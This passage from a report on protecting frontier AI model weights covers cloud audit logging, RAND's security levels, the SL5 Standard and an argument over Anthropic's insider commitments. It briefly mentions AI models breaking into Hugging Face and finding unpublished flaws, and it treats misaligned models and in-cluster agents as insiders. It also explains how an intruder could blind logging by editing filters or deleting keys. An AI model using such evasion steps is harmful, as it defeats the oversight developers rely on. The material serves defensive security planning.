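| Somebody deletes the bucket or breaks its policy | Compliance-mode lock, and a policy that only the deployment role can edit | A delivery error in the trail's status |
| Somebody disables or deletes the log's encryption key | Deny both actions to everyone in the account that holds the key | Any attempt to do either |
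| An account or region falls outside the trail | Forbid accounts to leave, and block regions the developer doesn't use | An account that has sent no records for an hour |
| Records arrive late | Cap the rate at which data can leave | Live events, which arrive sooner than log files |
| Nobody reads the alarms | Name a person on duty with authority to stop a run | A regular drill |

The SCP in the weights account protects only trails that the account owns. An organization trail needs the same protection in the account that manages it. According to AWS's *Organization delegated administrator*, up to three member accounts can manage these trails, and an intruder could stop the trails from any of them. The management account can always stop them too, which is the best reason for a second trail that delivers to a different organization. The management account's administrators could also stop the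 second trail, but the locked files it had already delivered would remain.

Auditors need a read-only policy. AWS's ready-made policy AWSCloudTrail_FullAccess is unsuitable for them because its holders can disable or reconfigure the most important auditing functions in their accounts.

A changed filter is the hardest of these failures to notice, because the trail keeps running and its digests stay valid. CloudTrail can filter data events by the caller's identity. An intruder who can edit the filters could exclude one role, use that role to read the weights, and then restore the old settings. Changing the filters is a management event, so the alarm should go off as soon as they change.

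Compliance mode prevents the log files from being deleted, but nobody can read them if an intruder deletes the key that encrypted them. AWS waits at least seven days before deleting a key, so an alarm on the deletion request gives the developer time to cancel it. A faulty key policy or bucket policy also stops new records from being delivered. CloudTrail creates an organization trail even if one of these policies is faulty, so a trail can appear in every account's list without delivering anything.

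A developer can test most of the chain with a heartbeat. Every few minutes, a small program reads a dummy file in the weights bucket, and a second program, in another organization, raises an alarm if the matching log entry doesn't arrive. This would reveal a stopped trail, a missing key or a broken bucket policy without anyone having to anticipate the failure. It wouldn't reveal a filter that leaves out only the intruder's role.

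CloudTrail usually delivers records within about five minutes, and Microsoft gives a delay of 3 to 20 minutes for Azure's activity log. An intruder copying data at full network speed could finish before anyone responds to an alarm. The alarm would still help the developer change its keys, close the route and work out what it lost. Limits on outbound traffic make the alarm more useful because they slow the copying and give people time to act.

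### Whether logs have caught intruders

Public cases suggest that logs are better for reconstructing an intrusion than for stopping one. In March 2019 an intruder used the credentials of a machine's role to copy data about roughly 106 million people from Capital One's storage on AWS. The bank's logs recorded the intruder's commands, and investigators later used them to trace the theft. But the bank didn't learn of the theft until July, when an outsider emailed it. Reading from a bucket with role credentials looked enough like ordinary work that no alarm stopped the intruder, and an intruder using a training role to read checkpoints would look the same.

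The State Department detected the Storm-0558 intrusion using a log it was already paying extra for. Similarly, a developer has to pay for data event logging on a weights bucket before an intrusion if it wants those records afterward.

In 2026, logging helped OpenAI connect its models to the attack on Hugging Face, but only about a week after the attack ended. The investigation began with an alert on identity-related calls. A better log would not have changed the response to an earlier warning on June 27, because the responders already had the facts and misjudged how serious they were.

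A log of storage reads could also have shown whether strangers had used the link to Microsoft's exposed research storage, a question left open in Microsoft's description of the incident.

These cases can't give a detection rate, because companies disclose only intrusions that somebody found, which excludes a theft that left no log entry and led to no customer complaint. A developer can measure its own rate by putting a worthless model of realistic size in the weights bucket and asking a trusted colleague to steal it with a copied credential, then by copying between buckets, then from inside a training job. The useful results are how many minutes pass before a person responds and how many terabytes have left by then.

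## Which attackers cloud separation can stop

An alarm that gets a person to respond within ten minutes may stop a criminal who bought a stolen password, but it does little against an intelligence agency that has spent a year preparing to copy the weights in three minutes. RAND based its five security levels on such differences between attackers. Its researchers sorted attackers by resources and skill, then asked more than 30 specialists from government, security companies and AI developers what a system would need to withstand each group.

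| Level | Attacker it should stop | Storage of weights and network isolation | Independent layers of defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Standard cloud data centers, access controls and an access log | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, keys in a key management system, access only from the internal network or a VPN | Not specified |
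| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Central, restricted storage on dedicated devices, a secure cloud network where one is used, and narrow software interfaces to the weights | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, with hardware limits on how fast data can leave | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for weights in production use | 8 |

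Each RAND security level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks for a system at that level.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed more deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND presents its lists as benchmarks for calibration, not as a complete standard, so any rating near the top of the scale is rough.

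### Placing the cloud boundaries on the scale

According to RAND, weights stored with a standard cloud provider already meet its data center requirements for SL1 and SL2. SL2 also requires hardware sign-in keys and logs that staff can add to but not edit, which match the login protections and locked log storage described earlier.

The weights account is harder to assign to a security level. RAND puts central, restricted storage at SL3, and a separate account is a natural way to provide it. But SL3 also requires that people reach the weights only through software that makes them hard to copy. In the six-account layout, the roles for training and evaluation jobs can read whole checkpoint files, so anyone who takes over one of those jobs gets the files. To meet the access requirement, the developer would need a small service that runs tests on a model and returns only the results.

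Closed virtual networks and a data perimeter correspond to RAND's "secure cloud network", which is also part of SL3. A separate organization for the weights keeps out the research organization's top administrators, but both organizations run on the same provider's software, so this separation doesn't raise the security level by itself.

The weights bucket seems to have five layers of protection: its own policy, the key policy, the service control policy, the resource control policy and the endpoint policy. An outsider with one stolen password may have to get past several of them. However, AWS's permission software evaluates all five, so they amount to little more than one layer against an attacker who controls the management account. Client-side encryption with separately held keys would be a more convincing second layer because it would fail for different reasons.

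At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software assurances or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, and it wants hardware to enforce the important rules. Account boundaries, guardrails and software limits on outbound traffic all rely on software instead. A developer can rent confidential computing, with the limits described earlier, but it is only one of many SL4 measures.

| Boundary | Highest level it supports | Basis for the placement |
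|---|---|---|
| Standard cloud data center with access controls and an access log | SL1 | RAND |
| Provider's key service, hardware sign-in keys, logs that nobody can edit | SL2 | RAND |
| Approval by several people for access to weights | SL3 | RAND |
| Separate weights account | SL3 | Inference from RAND's central, restricted storage |
| Closed virtual networks and a data perimeter | SL3 | Inference from RAND's secure cloud network |
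| Separate organization for weights | SL3 | Inference, since the provider's software still enforces it |
| Outbound limits set in software | SL3 | Inference, since RAND requires hardware limits at SL4 |
| Confidential computing | SL4 | RAND |
| All of these together in an ordinary public region | SL3 at best | Inference |

Even SL3 requires much more than separate cloud accounts. RAND's list of measures for that level includes an insider threat program, continuous penetration testing and suppliers whose security matches the developer's own.

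The scale has no separate category for an AI agent inside the cluster. Such an agent starts with an insider's access, which suggests SL3, and RAND advises defenders at that level to assume that attackers have unexpected access or know of unpublished flaws. The models that broke into Hugging Face found such flaws. They also worked in far greater numbers than disgruntled employees could, so SL3 may be too low a target for zones that run capable models.

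### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what the top level would require in practice. Version 0.1 mainly covers measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and adds them to a US government catalog of security controls. The standard is meant to defend against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

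All work on protected models takes place on a network with no outside connections. The network can span several sites, but traffic between them must pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

Inside this network, weight enclaves hold every system that handles the weights directly, including those for training models, running them and studying their inner workings. Only tested and signed code runs there, and nobody may write and run code interactively. When a protected model writes an experiment, the experiment runs on a confined machine outside the enclave.

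Each enclave occupies a single facility and has no network link to any other enclave. A device at its edge physically limits how much data can leave, and larger transfers have to be carried on encrypted disks. Training one model across several sites may therefore be impossible, or may need a new method. One speculative option is to carry training updates between sites once a day.

They leave the size of the limit open. If the device let out 63 kilobytes a second, copying out a two-terabyte model would take a year. At about four bytes per token, that limit allows roughly 16,000 tokens a second, enough for some 300 AI agents writing 50 tokens a second each. That might support a research group but not a public service with millions of users. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave. RAND's experts disagreed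 about such limits: some considered them extremely useful, others ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

A limit of this kind protects only large things. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's approach to the techniques that make training more efficient. Between 2012 and 2023, such techniques halved the computing power needed to reach a given performance about every eight months. A person can memorize one and leave with it. These techniques are mostly in the research zone, which cloud layouts leave the most open, so a developer can protect its weights well and still lose the methods that produced them.

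The physical requirements are adapted from the rules US intelligence agencies follow for rooms that hold secret material. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken enclosure, normally without windows and with shielding against radio signals. Entrances have interlocking doors, and no wireless devices are allowed inside. Two people with the highest level of vetting must be present at all times.

Some of the required hardware doesn't exist yet. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that protect the weights even from the computer that hosts them. They note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on protections in the host's processor, and that commercial designs don't try to resist physical attack. They also doubt whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether any long-distance link can resist the strongest states. The draft treats misaligned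 models as a kind of insider but includes no measures specific to them.

### RAND's design for running finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a facility only for running models that are already trained. The design divides the facility into strictly separated parts joined by data diodes, devices that physically let data pass in only one direction. Engineers would keep the critical components small and use mathematical proofs to check that the rules for moving data between the parts work as intended.

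RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and that more research was needed before such a system could serve production models. It now considers an SL5 facility possible with proven technology if users accept limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. It therefore recommends the design only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The two conclusions are compatible because a facility that runs a fixed model for a few users avoids much of what makes training hard to protect. Training is harder to protect partly because researchers change the code every day and the cluster produces weights as well as reading them.

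Nobody has yet shown that the design works at scale. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step.

### Why account settings cannot meet either design

A developer might try to copy the SL5 Standard's enclave in an ordinary public region by denying every outbound route, blocking all private links and giving the weights their own organization. The result would still differ from the enclave in four ways that no setting can change.

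- **The control plane stays connected.** Administrators reach an ordinary region's programming interfaces from outside, and those interfaces can change every rule in the layout. The SL5 Standard prohibits external connections altogether.
- **The developer can't install hardware at the boundary.** A data diode or a physical limit on bandwidth has to sit on the cable, which belongs to the provider.
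- **Shared services handle the weights.** Storage and key services run large amounts of the provider's software for many customers, while an enclave permits only the minimum of approved code. Amazon's standard object storage also copies each file across at least three zones, and an enclave has to stay in one facility.
- **The provider chooses who enters the building.** A customer can't use a cloud policy to require two specially vetted people in the room or to shield the walls.

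A developer could avoid some of these problems by renting a whole site. It would then have to negotiate construction, staffing and a separate control plane with the provider, which is closer to commissioning a data center than to configuring an account.

### The case for staying with a large provider

Amazon and Microsoft already run regions for US classified work that are cut off from the public internet, so cloud software can work without outside connections. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build their complete standard on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud services that handle information classified up to Secret.

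Large providers also employ more security staff than most AI developers could hire. RAND advises small and medium-sized organizations to rely on large, trusted platforms, and warns that at the lower levels homemade security is more likely to add flaws than remove them. The 2026 tests found mistakes at GPU specialists that support this advice.

Owning the data center doesn't fix such mistakes. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared common security standards with the needs of data centers that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models. It found that the standards were not written for these sites, so operators have to treat the sites as traditional data centers or invent their own controls. Machines in a training cluster exchange so much data that ordinary inspection tools may not keep up, and an intruder in the network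 that manages the hardware can spread through the whole cluster.

These are strong arguments against a small private facility, but they don't show that an ordinary region can stop the strongest attackers. The classified regions serve government agencies and their contractors, and a commercial developer can't simply open an account there. These regions may also not be secure enough, because RAND's SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information, which is above Impact Level 6, and the SL5 Standard adds enclaves and bandwidth limits. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Nevo argued that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier models and defend them against top-priority state operations. Nevo was the first author of RAND's 2024 report and was making a case for government funding, which he expected to reach tens of billions of dollars.

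Large staffs haven't prevented serious failures at cloud providers, such as the theft of Microsoft's signing key. A large provider is also a more rewarding target, because one such key can open many customers' accounts.

The case for isolation also has weaknesses. Among its examples of past attacks, RAND cites research on 15 years of state efforts to cross gaps between disconnected networks. The SL5 Standard would let a company's own security chief certify its rooms, but it questions whether such certification provides real assurance. A carelessly run private enclave could be easier to steal from than a well-run weights account.

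For a developer worried mainly about criminals and ordinary insiders, careful separation on a large cloud is probably the better choice. Stopping the strongest states would take a purpose-built, isolated facility, and a large cloud provider might be best able to run one.

### What developers have promised

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, as adopted in May 2025, covers attackers including criminal groups, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees and state programs that use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes states that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with comparable resources, and "sophisticated" insiders, defined as those with access, or the ability to request access, to systems that process the weights. This is close to SL3 on RAND's scale, except that it leaves out the insiders best placed to steal a model, though that comparison is an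 inference. The isolated networks that Anthropic is prototyping would go further.

In 2025, Nevo criticized the other two leading developers. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI did not commit to concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. OpenAI has since described concrete measures for Astra, but it still hasn't promised which attackers they will stop.

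Current best practice at frontier developers falls short of SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The institute hosts the group behind the SL5 Standard. The group wants American developers to be able to reach SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. Security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the standard, but according to the document, contributing doesn't imply endorsement.

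### Whether a provider's staff count as insiders

The forum post that accused Anthropic of probably breaking its own policy argued that executives at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, whose data centers run Anthropic's models, could order a theft, and that Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams. The list of attackers didn't settle whether that promise covered those executives.

An Anthropic security official replied that the company extends its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys models, including clouds. The critic asked whether that held even if a provider's senior executives supported the theft. Anthropic then said that its policy excludes sophisticated insiders. A second Anthropic employee added that the scenario was outside the policy's scope and mattered little for models whose main danger was misuse by individuals or small terrorist groups.

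The dispute was therefore about the meaning of "insider". The critic took it to mean Anthropic's own staff, perhaps 50 to 100 of whom would have the relevant access. Including everyone at the providers who could reach the machines would raise the number to 2,000 or 3,000, by the critic's estimate. The second Anthropic employee doubted that thousands of people at the providers had authorized access to weights. But the employee conceded that the policy referred to access to *systems*, couldn't explain why, and promised to push for clearer wording.

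The critic reads the text more accurately, since the policy's list of attackers names "internal employees" and treats corporate spies separately. Anthropic's view of the danger is also reasonable. The critic estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of the three providers would consider such a theft worth attempting within a year. Others replied that even this was far too high because executives would risk prison.

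RAND's measures offer a way to settle the question without agreeing on a definition. At SL3, a developer's suppliers need security that matches its own, and RAND lists theft approved by an organization's leaders as a separate method of attack. A developer that claims SL3 for models on rented machines therefore has to account for the risk from the provider's staff, whatever it calls them. Cloud accounts and guardrails do little to reduce that risk, so the developer has to rely on the provider's vetting and on the contract terms and client-side encryption described earlier.
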